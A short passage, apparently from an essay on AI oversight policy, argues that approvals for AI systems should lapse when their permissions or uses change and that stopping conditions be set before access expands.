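The decision should expire when the system or its use changes. A hospital model that gains permission to change prescriptions needs a new review, as does a security model that starts improving its own software. Before they expand access, reviewers also need to set the conditions for stopping, because a developer with millions of paying customers will find it much harder to withdraw a system.
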